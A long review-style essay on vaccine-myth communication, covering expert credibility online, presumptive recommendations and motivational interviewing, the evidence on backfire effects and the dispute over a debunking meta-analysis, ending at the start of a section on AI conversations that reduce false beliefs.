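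Participants without inoculation still said they believed the honest and informed source most. They could judge the sources when asked, but did not use that judgement when reasoning about the story. Inoculation may have prompted people to use it. It also made them less likely to guess the false explanation in stories that had never mentioned it, so some of the benefit may have come from general caution.

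All these experiments used fictional events that participants had no reason to care about. A parent who has worried for years that vaccines cause autism has heard the claim many times and from people they know. The results are a guide to how people weigh a speaker, but they are weak evidence of how far one sentence from a doctor can shift an established belief, and no evidence of whether the child gets the vaccine.

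### Doctors among strangers online

On social media, a doctor is usually one unfamiliar account among many. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health information* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies comparing health messages from experts with messages from ordinary users. In a combined analysis of 16 results from ten papers, experts were more persuasive by Hedges' g = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.387). This is a small effect (g is nearly the same measure as Cohen's d), and the lower end of the interval is almost zero. Individual doctors were no more or less persuasive than organisations such as the CDC.

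The effect of an expert label varied widely between studies, and about 95% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Simmonds and colleagues estimated, adding an expert label would make a message less persuasive in about three settings out of ten. In one of the studies, 956 Americans watched TikTok videos about depression and suicide. They rated a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom as more credible than a speaker in business-casual clothes who said they were a clinical psychologist. In another study, a correction from the CDC reduced misperceptions about the Zika virus more than one from an ordinary user did.

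Other clues about credibility may explain some of the differences. In a study of 63 people, a doctor's tweets about weight loss were more persuasive than an ordinary user's if the accounts had many followers, but less persuasive if they had few. In a study about HIV, an expert source lost its advantage when it recommended a testing app that was not available. Two other papers looked for similar patterns and found none, so Simmonds and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

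Researchers suggest several reasons why the average effect is so small. Readers may not notice who posted a message. They may doubt, with some reason, that the account belongs to a real doctor, because X began selling its verification badge in 2022. They may also value what patients know from living with an illness. The experiments can't test that last idea well, because most gave the expert and the ordinary user the same words and changed only the name, picture or badge.

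An older meta-analysis, cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, estimated the effect of source credibility on attitudes at d = 0.35 to 0.42. That is about twice as large, but the meta-analysis covered credibility as a whole, including trustworthiness, and was not limited to health or social media.

Many of the measures in the newer review were ratings of how credible a message or its source seemed. Someone can find a doctor's post credible and keep their old opinion, so the estimate of 0.20 may overstate the effect on beliefs. It is also an estimate for sources people did not know personally. A family doctor does not have to prove to patients that they are a doctor, and patients have other evidence about whether the doctor is honest.

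### Does evidence make up for a lack of trust?

A doctor with one minute to recommend a vaccine could describe the trial results or show that they have the child's interests at heart. *The doctor knows or the evidence shows* (Kikut, 2023) compared these approaches in an online experiment about vaccinating children against COVID-19, conducted with 398 American parents in December 2021 and January 2022.

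Every parent read a quotation from a fictional Dr. Taylor Clark that ended by recommending the vaccine to everyone eligible. One group read only that recommendation. Another also read a trust cue, in which Dr. Clark, speaking as a parent, said their own children had been vaccinated. A third group read evidence instead of the trust cue: trials with thousands of children had found the vaccine over 91% effective, and fewer than 0.01% had serious side effects. The last group read shortened versions of the trust cue and the evidence. Parents then rated how much they agreed with statements about the vaccine's safety and benefits, and Kikut combined the ratings into a scale from 1 (most opposed) to 7 (most in favour).

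| | No evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No trust cue | 4.24 | 4.80 |
| Trust cue | 4.98 | 4.92 |

The trust cue alone raised belief by 0.74 points (d = 0.41), and evidence alone raised it by 0.56 (d = 0.29). Parents who read both averaged 4.92, rather than the 5.54 expected if the two gains had added up. This was slightly below the average for parents who read only the trust cue.

Kikut's explanation draws on dual-process theories of persuasion, which hold that people rely on shortcuts such as "this doctor seems honest" when they cannot easily judge the arguments, and do so less when they have good arguments in front of them. Trust and evidence would then partly substitute for each other. In support, Kikut cites a study that followed American adults over time and found that trust in experts predicted later COVID-19 vaccination less strongly among people who already believed the vaccines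 were safe and effective.

The experiment is weak evidence for this. The combined group's shortfall on the belief scale could have been due to chance (p = 0.10), and Kikut estimates that a reliable test would have needed about 1,100 parents. The shortfall in how persuasive parents thought the message would be was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but those ratings are predictions rather than a measure of actual persuasion. The combined message also had to be the same length as the others, so it had a weaker trust cue and less evidence. Half of each may have had about the same effect on parents as the whole of one.

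Evidence also cannot replace trust in a doctor unless the listener can judge it, for example by following the reasoning or looking up the figures in a source they trust. Parents in the experiment could not check the trials, so they had only Dr. Clark's word that the vaccine was 91% effective. Someone who thinks the doctor would hide a vaccine's dangers has no more reason to accept the doctor's statistics than the doctor's recommendation.

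Kikut suggests that clear evidence may be a good way to reach people who distrust experts. The experiment did not test this, since it varied what the doctor said and did not compare trusting parents with distrustful ones. Even without the trust cue, parents rated Dr. Clark's trustworthiness at 4.6 out of 6 on average, so most were not deeply suspicious. A better test would recruit parents who distrust doctors and give some of them evidence they could check themselves.

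The trust cue is also a kind of evidence. A doctor who secretly thought a vaccine was dangerous might still recommend it to patients, but would be much less likely to give it to their own children. In the Bayesian model, the cue makes the doctor's statement seem less likely if the vaccine were harmful, provided the parent believes that the doctor's children had it.

### What doctors say to parents

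Doctors often introduce a vaccine without giving any evidence. In a presumptive recommendation, the doctor announces that the child is due for a vaccine, as in "Sara is due for 2 shots today." In a participatory opening, the doctor asks what the parent would like to do or how they feel about vaccines. According to *Use of presumptive recommendations and other strategies to encourage HPV vaccine uptake*, a 2025 report of a national survey, 58% of American primary care professionals said they most often used a presumptive recommendation to introduce the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer.

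Interest in the approach grew from studies in which Opel and colleagues observed doctors talking with parents about early childhood vaccines. Parents were less likely to object after a presumptive opening, and more likely to have accepted all the recommended vaccines by the end of the visit. But doctors choose how to begin, and they may announce the shots to parents they know have always agreed while asking the opinion of those who have refused before. Presumptive openings would then be associated with acceptance even if the wording had no effect.

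In a randomised trial published in 2017, Brewer and colleagues compared two ways of raising the HPV vaccine with parents at 30 clinics in North Carolina. Clinicians at ten clinics had an hour's training in announcing that children were due for the vaccine, those at another ten had an hour's training in opening a conversation about it, and those at the remaining ten had no training. The two courses differed only in how clinicians raised the subject. Both taught clinicians to respond to worries by asking for the parent's main concern, acknowledging it without judgement, expressing commitment to the child's health and explaining the science.

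The share of 11- and 12-year-olds who had started the HPV vaccine series rose by 5.4 percentage points more in clinics with announcement training than in those with no training (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.7), or about one extra child for every 19 patients of that age. Clinics with conversation training did no better than those with none. *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage* rates the certainty of this evidence as very low, because of the risk of bias and the wide range of plausible effects. The researchers assigned clinics to groups before recruiting them, which may have introduced bias because the clinics that agreed to take part could have differed between groups.

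The trial compared training courses, and clinicians didn't follow them strictly. Malo, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training for introducing HPV vaccination?*, surveyed the 83 trained clinicians who could prescribe vaccines. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), those with announcement training rated their use of announcements at 4.0 a month later, while those with conversation training rated theirs at 3.3. Both groups had averaged about 2.5 before the training. Clinicians also found announcements easier to use and more likely to save time. Conversation training may have failed partly because busy clinicians found it hard to put into practice. If so, a clinician who is good at such conversations might do better than the trial suggests.

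Malo and colleagues questioned only clinicians, so we don't know whether parents in the announcement group changed their views of the vaccine. It seems unlikely that many did. The announcement "Your child is due for three vaccines" doesn't mention safety or correct any myth. It presents vaccination as the expected next step, and a parent with mild doubts may agree to it and still have those doubts. Uptake can therefore rise without reducing belief in myths.

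The approach may have a cost in goodwill. *Exploration of Vaccination Attitudes Among Parents and Caregivers in a Rural Appalachian Health Clinic* cites earlier research in which parents were more likely to accept vaccines after a presumptive opening but less satisfied with the visit, and the reverse after a participatory one. Leask and colleagues, whose objections appear in *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy*, argued that going along with a doctor isn't the same as agreeing, and that lost trust could eventually reduce vaccination. Neither the HPV trial nor the observational studies followed families for long enough to find out. (Whether presumptive wording is manipulative is a separate question from whether it works.)

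### Motivational interviewing

Some parents refuse when a doctor uses presumptive language, announcing that a vaccine is due. Many guidelines recommend that the doctor then try motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. If a parent is worried about autism, the doctor might ask what the parent has heard rather than list studies, repeat the concern back to check their understanding, and ask what the parent hopes the vaccine would do for the child. The doctor then asks permission to share some information, gives it briefly and asks what the parent makes of it. A 2024 report from the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited in *Successful Interventions to Improve Pediatric Vaccine Uptake in Hesitant Cohorts*, includes both presumptive language and motivational interviewing among its strategies.

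The largest test of the combination in young children whose parents had doubts about vaccines found no overall benefit. Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, randomly assigned 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado to train their clinicians or carry on as usual. Trained clinicians were to open with an announcement and switch to motivational interviewing if a parent objected. All parents of young babies filled in a short questionnaire about vaccines. For the 937 children whose parents had negative attitudes, the researchers checked vaccination records up to the age of 19 months.

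In the trained clinics, 22% of these children had received every recommended dose on time, compared with 18% in the others. The difference could easily have been due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 1.45, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 3.04). The researchers also added up how late each dose was, as a percentage of the longest possible delay. The average was worse in the trained clinics (32% against 24%), but the difference was not significant after adjusting for variation among clinics and between the states.

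Results differed by state. In Washington, 30% of children in the trained clinics were fully on time, compared with 17% in the others, a statistically significant difference. In Colorado, the figures were 16% and 19%. The researchers had not planned to analyse the states separately and could not explain why they differed, so the Washington result needs to be confirmed in a new trial before anyone relies on it.

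The trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Children at the same clinic had more similar vaccination records than the researchers had expected, so each extra child added less information. They calculate that they would have needed 62 clinics and 1,550 parents. The pandemic also stopped them from filming enough visits to check whether clinicians used the method. They recorded parents' attitudes only at the start of the trial, so the trial cannot show whether the conversations changed any beliefs, even in Washington.

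In some conversations, doctors may never have started motivational interviewing. *Recognising and Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy That Is Not Always Directly Voiced by a Child's Parents*, a 2026 commentary, points out that the method begins only when a parent openly resists. A nervous parent may instead ask whether a shot can wait a few months. The doctor explains the schedule correctly, the parent stops asking questions, and neither mentions the worry that prompted the question.

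Results for older children are more encouraging. Opel and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which training clinicians to combine the presumptive format with motivational interviewing increased HPV vaccination among adolescents. That trial included all parents, most of whom have no strong objection to vaccines. The method may do much less for parents who have already decided against vaccination than for those who are mildly uncertain. An earlier randomised trial of training doctors in a different method for talking with parents about early childhood vaccines also found no benefit.

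### How doctors earn and lose trust

Patients' accounts suggest that trust comes more from years of contact than from any technique. For *Exploring Vaccine Hesitancy, Structural Barriers, and Trust in Vaccine Information*, Richman, Schwartz and colleagues (2025) held 12 focus groups with 119 people in rural North Carolina, most of them Black and many older. Nearly six in ten trusted healthcare providers "a lot", while 8% said the same of the government. One participant said that people follow a doctor who has seen the whole family for many years and whose advice has proved correct.

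Each time a doctor's diagnosis turns out to be right, the patient gains evidence that the doctor's next piece of advice will be right too. A doctor in a video has no such record with the viewer, and neither does an agency that prevents illness, because people rarely know which illnesses they avoided.

However, a doctor who recommends a flu shot can lose patients' trust over an illness the shot did not cause. Several participants had stopped getting flu shots because they or a relative had caught flu after having one, and five said that the vaccine causes flu, which it cannot do. Doctors might prevent this loss of trust by warning patients beforehand that the vaccine does not stop every case, since a later illness would then be consistent with the warning.

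Some participants distrusted doctors who "pushed" vaccines. One had told a doctor treating them for something else to stick to that and stop urging them to get COVID-19 shots.

In the model, a doctor who bluntly contradicts a myth that a patient already believes can lose much of the patient's trust and barely change their mind, even when the advice is sound. Suppose a patient is 90% sure that a myth is true and thinks their doctor is equally likely to be reliable or biased. A reliable doctor would deny the myth 95% of the time if it were false and 10% of the time if it were true, while a biased doctor would deny it 95% of the time if it were false and 90% if it were true. When the doctor denies the myth, the patient's belief in it should fall only from 90% to 83%. Their belief that the doctor is reliable should fall from 50% to 17%, because someone who thinks the myth is probably true would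 expect a denial mainly from a biased doctor. If the patient had started out 50% sure of the myth, their belief in it should fall to 34% and their belief that the doctor is reliable to 36%.

Listening first may limit the damage to patients' trust, but this is still a guess, because none of the trials of doctors' wording measured trust before and after. Parents were more satisfied after participatory openings, which suggests that they like to be asked. A doctor who knows what a patient already believes can also decide whether to correct it now or at a later visit.

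Other trusted figures do not always send people to a doctor. Richman and colleagues also spoke to local leaders, including pastors and teachers, and people in every group advised others to "do your own research". Some leaders added that this meant using reliable websites or asking the health department. One warned that a doctor or a pastor "could tell you anything".

Even strong trust does not guarantee vaccination. At the rural Appalachian clinic, parents and caregivers reported high trust in their healthcare provider, yet uptake was low. In North Carolina, nearly every focus group said people had trouble getting to appointments, and some participants wanted vaccines they could not afford.

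## Can correcting a myth strengthen it?

A correction can cause a backfire effect, in which people believe a myth more strongly than they would have without the correction. This possibility alarmed fact-checkers and journalists in the 2010s, and *The Debunking Handbook*, a 2011 guide for science communicators, treated it as a real risk.

Psychologists have proposed two ways a correction could strengthen a myth. In a worldview backfire effect, a correction threatens people's political views or identity, and they defend themselves by thinking of arguments for the myth. If they think of enough, they end up with more reasons to believe it than they started with. In a familiarity backfire effect, the correction itself makes the myth more familiar. The sentence "The COVID-19 vaccine will not alter your DNA" pairs the vaccine with altered DNA, and a reader may later remember the pairing but forget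 the "not". This idea builds on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen repeatedly.

A worldview backfire should affect only people with a stake in the myth. A familiarity backfire could affect anyone, especially people who had never heard the myth, and it should grow as people forget the correction. If familiarity were the problem, a health agency should leave out the myth and state only the facts, but that would do little for people who felt their identity was under attack.

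### Weapons in Iraq

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) made the worldview effect famous with *When Corrections Fail*. In autumn 2005, they asked 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a mock news story. In it, President Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students' version added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had held such weapons just before the invasion.

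The correction made no difference on average. But among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who read it agreed that Iraq had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among everyone else, the figures were 13% and 22%.

Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust of the media could not easily explain this, since people who distrust a source should ignore it rather than move the other way. Under Bayes' rule, a denial can raise belief in a claim, but only if the listener thinks the source is more likely to deny the claim when it is true than when it is false. For example, someone who was 50% sure the weapons existed, and expected reporters to deny them 90% of the time if they existed and 60% if they did not, should end up 60% sure after a denial. A person would need an unusually low opinion of reporters to expect that pattern. In a later experiment, Nyhan and Reifler attributed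 the stories to either *The New York Times* or Fox News and found no detectable difference in how well the corrections worked.

A simpler explanation is chance. Judging by the percentages, about four students' answers account for the whole jump among conservatives. Sainani and Nuzzo, two statisticians who host the podcast *Normal Curves*, reanalysed the original data and found that most of the effect came from students who called themselves "conservative", rather than "somewhat" or "very" conservative. Among these students, average agreement with the myth was 4.2 out of 5 for those who saw the correction and 2.8 for those who didn't, but each group had only five students. All four "very conservative" students happened to be in the group that saw no correction.

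When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment with 197 students in spring 2006, the result reversed, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. They suggested that conservatives might have come to care less about the war, or that the simpler wording might have changed the result. The correction still backfired among conservatives who called Iraq the most important issue, but there were only eight of them. A correction about whether tax cuts raise revenue also backfired among conservatives, though the effect was small, and one about stem cell research did not backfire.

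### Fifty-two more issues

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. Over five experiments, they showed more than 10,100 people misleading claims by politicians of both parties, with or without corrections, on 52 issues. They chose divisive issues, where backfire seemed most likely, and found no backfire on any of them. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. People still moved towards the facts when a correction contradicted a politician on their own side, though somewhat less.

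Even if corrections had no effect, a researcher who tested 52 issues would expect to find some backfires by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. Half of these false alarms, or 2.5% of all tests, would look like backfires. That comes to 52 × 0.025 = 1.3 false backfires on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.975⁵², or 73%. Testing liberals, moderates and conservatives separately would triple the tests to 156 and the expected false backfires to 3.9.

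Wood and Porter probably found no backfire because the corrections worked. When a correction clearly improves people's beliefs, a backfire can appear only if chance variation outweighs the whole improvement. An earlier draft of their paper, covering 36 issues and 8,100 people, reported one backfire, on Iraq's weapons. The journalism institute Poynter (2016) reported that a simpler wording of the same correction changed the result.

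Nyhan and Reifler later ran a study with Wood and Porter that again found no worldview backfire, and Nyhan has since said publicly that the evidence changed his mind.

### Fewer false beliefs, lower intentions

Two studies that are harder to dismiss found that correcting vaccine myths reduced false beliefs but made the most worried people less willing to vaccinate.

For *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues surveyed 1,759 American parents. They measured the parents' attitudes to vaccines, then about 12 days later showed each parent one of five texts. One used CDC material to explain that the evidence does not link the MMR vaccine to autism. Three others described the diseases the vaccine prevents, through a list of symptoms, photographs of sick children or a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles. The control group read about feeding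 birds.

A year later, *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) tested a CDC correction of the myth that the flu vaccine can give people flu. In its sample of 1,000 American adults, 43% thought the myth was at least somewhat accurate. The table shows the results for the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines and for the quarter of adults most concerned about side effects.

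| Group | Measure | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable parents | Strongly agree that some vaccines cause autism | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| Least favourable parents | Very likely to give a future child the MMR vaccine | 70% | 45% |
| Adults most concerned about side effects | Think the flu vaccine can cause flu | 70% | 51% |
| Adults most concerned about side effects | Likely to get a flu vaccine | 46% | 27% |

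Neither correction significantly changed intentions among less worried people. Strictly speaking, neither study found a backfire effect, because belief in the myths fell. But a health agency is unlikely to want more accurate beliefs about autism if they come with fewer vaccinations.

Nyhan and his colleagues suspect that worried people defended their overall view of vaccines by thinking of other objections. A parent who can no longer blame the vaccine for autism might think instead about seizures, or about how many shots babies get. The flu paper makes the more general point that correcting myths should make people more willing to be vaccinated if the myths cause them to avoid vaccines, but correcting them one at a time will probably achieve little if they mainly express a general dislike of vaccines. General distrust could also explain why people without a trusted doctor believe more myths.

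The evidence for a fall in intentions to vaccinate is stronger than the evidence for the Iraq result. The fall appeared in two national samples, and Nyhan and colleagues had predicted it for the parents least favourable to vaccines (they had also predicted that these parents would believe the myth more strongly, which did not happen). But the groups were small. About 80 of the most concerned adults would have read the flu correction, with about 80 more in the control group. By a rough calculation, results from groups of that size are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 4 to 34 percentage points. The parents were also predicting what they would do for a future child, whom many may never have. Neither study recorded who got vaccinated.

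Later tests have not supported the finding. According to the political science website PoliSciData, a 2017 replication of the flu experiment did not reproduce the backfire. A British experiment on childhood vaccines, described below, found no loss of willingness to vaccinate, even among people with stronger anti-vaccine views. Researchers are still studying the risk. *Different vaccination debunking interventions*, a randomised experiment published in August 2025, was designed to estimate both the benefits and the "backfiring" of three common ways of structuring a vaccine correction.

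In the MMR study, messages that did not mention autism also backfired. Photographs of sick children increased belief that vaccines cause autism, and the mother's story raised the share of parents least favourable to vaccines who thought serious side effects were very likely from 7.7% to 13.8%. Frightening material may have made parents more anxious about anything to do with the vaccine. The British experiment also tested a fear-based message but did not find this effect.

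### Repeating the myth

Much of the early case for familiarity backfire rested on a study that no journal published. In the mid-2000s, Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz gave people a CDC flyer that labelled statements about the flu vaccine as myths or facts. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) calls this the only clear demonstration of the effect. The paper reports that people who read the flyer misremembered many myths as facts 30 minutes later, and had more negative attitudes to the vaccine than people who had not read it.

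Researchers had been citing the study for years without being able to check it. Sainani then found a copy of the manuscript in an internet archive, and its figures do not support the usual account. People who read the flyer rated the vaccine's importance at 3 out of 9, compared with 4 in the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance. The two groups' intentions to get vaccinated were almost identical, at 3.2 and 3.1. The copy may not be the final draft.

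*Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017), a published study, seemed to provide better evidence that correcting a myth can strengthen it. A week after reading a booklet that set vaccine myths beside the facts, students in Britain and Italy believed more strongly that vaccines cause autism, and were less willing to vaccinate, than students who had read about medical errors. The same team's 2019 study of 60 parents found that the booklet increased false beliefs in much the same way.

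When Sainani checked the 2017 data, the groups did not look randomly assigned. Of the 134 students who started, 14 dropped out, yet exactly 30 remained in each of the four groups. More importantly, the control group was much less hesitant about vaccines before reading anything. Random assignment would produce differences that large in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The students who read the booklet may have ended up more sceptical because they were more sceptical at the start.

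Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 383 people in Britain. They added a condition designed to produce familiarity backfire, in which people read a list of myths labelled as false, with no facts to replace them. Neither this list nor the original booklet increased false beliefs or hesitancy, immediately or a week later. The booklet reduced belief in the myths, while the bare list had no significant effect. The results held among parents. Ecker and colleagues suggest the facts helped by giving people something to believe in place of the myth. They also note that the original study included Italians during a heated argument about compulsory vaccination, so some of the difference between the two studies' results could be real.

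The danger that a correction will strengthen a myth by making it familiar is more plausible for claims people have not heard before than for ones most adults have heard, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested this in three experiments with 1,156 people, reported in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*. Some participants read corrections of false claims they had not been shown, and the researchers measured how much they later relied on those claims when reasoning about the topic. The corrections did not backfire immediately or after a week. In the third experiment, people who were sceptical of a correction relied on the false claim more in their written answers, but not when they used rating scales. Prike and colleagues call this evidence mixed and recommend further tests. If those tests confirm the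 effect, an agency that corrects an obscure rumour could do some harm among people who distrust the agency.

A trial in Sierra Leone compared naming a myth with leaving it out. Maike Winters and colleagues recruited about 750 people in the capital, where 51% believed that mosquitoes cause typhoid and 59% that typhoid and malaria always occur together. They sent one group four audio dramas over WhatsApp in which actors playing doctors and nurses raised these myths and explained why they were wrong. A second group got four dramas with only the correct information, and a control group got two about breastfeeding. According to The Medical Republic's *Debunk health myths with these three steps*, both kinds of typhoid drama improved knowledge compared with the control group, and those who heard the myths challenged were better informed on every measure.

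Leaving out the myth was therefore no safer, and probably less effective. Someone who hears only that contaminated food and water spread typhoid may still think that mosquitoes do too. But beliefs about how typhoid spreads may have mattered little to people's identity in Sierra Leone, so the trial is better evidence about whether repeating a myth strengthens it by making it familiar than about how people respond to corrections about contested vaccines.

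The order of myth, fact and explanation in a correction seems to matter little, although some guides recommend starting with the fact rather than the myth. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* reports four experiments that compared different arrangements. Every arrangement substantially reduced belief in the myth compared with no correction, and the difference between correcting and not correcting was more than ten times the largest difference between arrangements.

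### When a shaky answer looks like backfire

People's survey answers vary even when their beliefs don't, and this can make a correction seem to backfire. Suppose everyone's settled belief in a myth is 5 out of 10, but mood and attention make them equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7. A correction then lowers everyone's settled belief to 4, and they are equally likely to answer 2, 4 or 6. Of the nine equally likely pairs of before and after answers, three show an increase (3 then 4, 3 then 6, and 5 then 6). A third of people would therefore seem more convinced of the myth, although the correction lowered everyone's belief in it. If answers varied by only half a point around the settled belief, no one would seem more convinced.

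In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested whether correcting a myth can strengthen belief in it, using two experiments with 388 and 532 Americans. People rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10, and rated them again three weeks later. Half read a correction after their first rating. The others did not, so changes in their ratings showed how consistently people rated each claim.

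No claim backfired more among people who had read corrections than among those who had not. Some claims produced more apparent backfires than others, and people tended to rate those claims inconsistently. The correlation between a claim's reliability (how consistently people rated it) and its backfire rate was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Backfire rates did not depend on how important people considered a claim or how strongly they believed it, contrary to the worldview theory, which predicts more backfire when either is high. Backfire rates did vary with a claim's familiarity or novelty, but familiarity did not consistently explain anything beyond what reliability explained.

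In an earlier review of 31 studies, members of the same team found that half the measures of belief used a single question and half combined several, which usually gives a steadier result. The single-question measures accounted for 81% of the reported backfires, so they were about four times as likely to show one as the combined measures.

Random inconsistency in people's answers should affect corrected and uncorrected groups equally, so a large trial with a control group can usually still measure the correction's effect. The inconsistency may not cancel out in a small subgroup, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues knew of no worldview backfire found outside a subgroup. However, their participants were ordinary online survey-takers, and committed conspiracy believers might react differently.

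### Do corrections of science myths work at all?

Even if corrections rarely do harm, they may do little good. In a 2023 meta-analysis of dozens of studies, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk science-related misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful (d = 0.19, 95% CI −0.06 to 0.43).

Critics of the paper quote a lower figure, d = 0.11, which comes from corrected data covering 245 effects from 75 studies. Simmons (2025) explains in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, that Chan and Albarracín found mistakes in how they had coded some effects. The lower figure's confidence interval also includes zero (−0.04 to 0.26), so the conclusion did not change.

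The larger dispute is about what the average measures. Some studies compare people who read a false claim and a correction with people who read only the claim, which measures the correction's effect. Others compare corrected people with people who never read the claim, which measures the claim's remaining influence. Chan and Albarracín gave the second kind of result a minus sign and averaged it with the first.

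In a made-up example, people who have never seen a claim rate it 20 out of 100, people who have seen it rate it 60, and the standard deviation is 25. The table shows how corrections of different strengths would score if researchers weighted both comparisons equally.

| Belief after correction | Effect of correction (d) | Remaining influence (d) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (no change) | 0 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
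| 50 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| 40 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 20 (myth's influence gone) | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

A correction that removes half of the claim's influence scores zero, and one that removes a quarter gets a negative score even though it helped. Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

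Butler, DeGutis and colleagues make the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in October 2025 in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They attribute the null result to pooling two different kinds of effect. They also estimate that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation.

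Chan and Albarracín defended their method in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Only 28% of the experiments allowed both comparisons, so pooling let them use more of the data. They mainly wanted to learn which conditions make corrections work better, not to estimate an overall average. They also found signs of publication bias in opposite directions. Results showing that corrections had weak effects seemed to be missing, as did results showing that little of the misinformation's influence remained after correction. The pooled results looked more balanced.

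The first two reasons make sense for studying what makes corrections work, but they don't justify interpreting zero as "no effect". The third is weak because combining two sets of results that lean in opposite directions will make them look more balanced whether or not their biases cancel out.

Chan and Albarracín also say that they never claimed corrections have no effect, and that only six of 52 citing papers misread them. But their count excludes papers that concluded from the pooled average that debunking is ineffective, which is the misreading that worried Butler and colleagues.

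The two sides hardly disagree about the size of the correction effect. Chan and Albarracín estimate it at d = 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50), and Simmons gets 0.48 from the same data with a different statistical model. On a 100-point belief scale with a standard deviation of 25, either figure means a drop of about 10 to 12 points. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) did a separate check for the Institute for Replication, which reruns published analyses. Their *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)* reproduced the main results with the original data and code, but the effect became significant under other standard methods of combining studies.

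Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies differ so much in their topics, corrections and quality. The average of 0.39 across topics such as climate change and vaccines rules out the idea that corrections generally have no effect, but it doesn't predict what one leaflet about measles will do. It may also be somewhat too high if the publication bias is real.

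### Fading and lingering influence

Albarracín and Swire-Thompson were on opposite sides of this dispute, but both helped write a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (APA), published the same month. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) describes backfire effects as "fairly rare" and says that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. All seven authors had to agree on every word. The APA adopted the recommendations in February 2024, before the latest arguments over the meta-analysis.

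The statement confirms that the continued influence effect, seen earlier in experiments with invented news stories, is robust. People may not fully work a correction into their understanding of the subject, or may not recall it when they need it. For example, a parent can accept that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism and still feel uneasy at the clinic.

Corrections also lose their effect as people forget them or forget that they came from a credible source. In the second experiment by Prike and colleagues, the effect of the corrections, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 among people questioned straight after reading but only 0.07 among those questioned a week later. The influence of the false claims also fell, from 0.43 to 0.15. These were invented stories, though, and participants had no reason to remember them. In the experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who had read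 corrections of real-world myths still held clearly more accurate beliefs three weeks later. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in which some of the benefit lasted for up to two years.

Effects on behaviour are smaller and less certain. Van der Linden and colleagues report that misinformation has large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small average effects on intentions. Few studies have measured behaviour, though one found that media coverage of the supposed link between MMR and autism reduced childhood vaccination in Italy. A correction can at most reverse the effect a myth has had. If a myth lowered vaccination by four percentage points among people who had heard it, a correction that removed half of its influence would recover two points at best, and fewer as people forgot the correction.

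The APA statement recommends combining corrections with methods that have been shown to change behaviour, such as counselling, skills training and incentives. It advises communicators to use sources the audience trusts, explain why a claim is false and what is true instead, and repeat corrections often. It also advises them to mention a myth only to correct it, and to keep the mention brief and less prominent than the correction. Ecker and colleagues argue that repeating the myth may even help, because it makes clear what the correction is about. Both positions are consistent with a leaflet that names the myth that vaccines cause autism and refutes it in detail, but neither supports a list of myths simply labelled "false".

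The other recommendations include teaching people in advance to recognise misleading claims, which the statement calls the first line of defence. This protection also fades, but reminders can make it last three months or more. The statement also calls for research funding, and for social media companies to share data and help limit the spread of harmful claims.

Most of these experiments showed corrections to people who had agreed to read them. Outside a study, people inclined to believe a myth often avoid corrections of it. Fact-checkers also have to investigate each claim separately, and new claims spread faster than they can answer them.

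## AI conversations that reduce false beliefs, and what makes them work

A leaflet gives every reader the same answer, but two people can believe the same myth for different reasons. One parent may think vaccines cause autism because of a cousin's child, and another because of a film about a cover-up. An AI assistant can respond to each parent's reasons within seconds, and psychologists have been testing whether these responses change minds.

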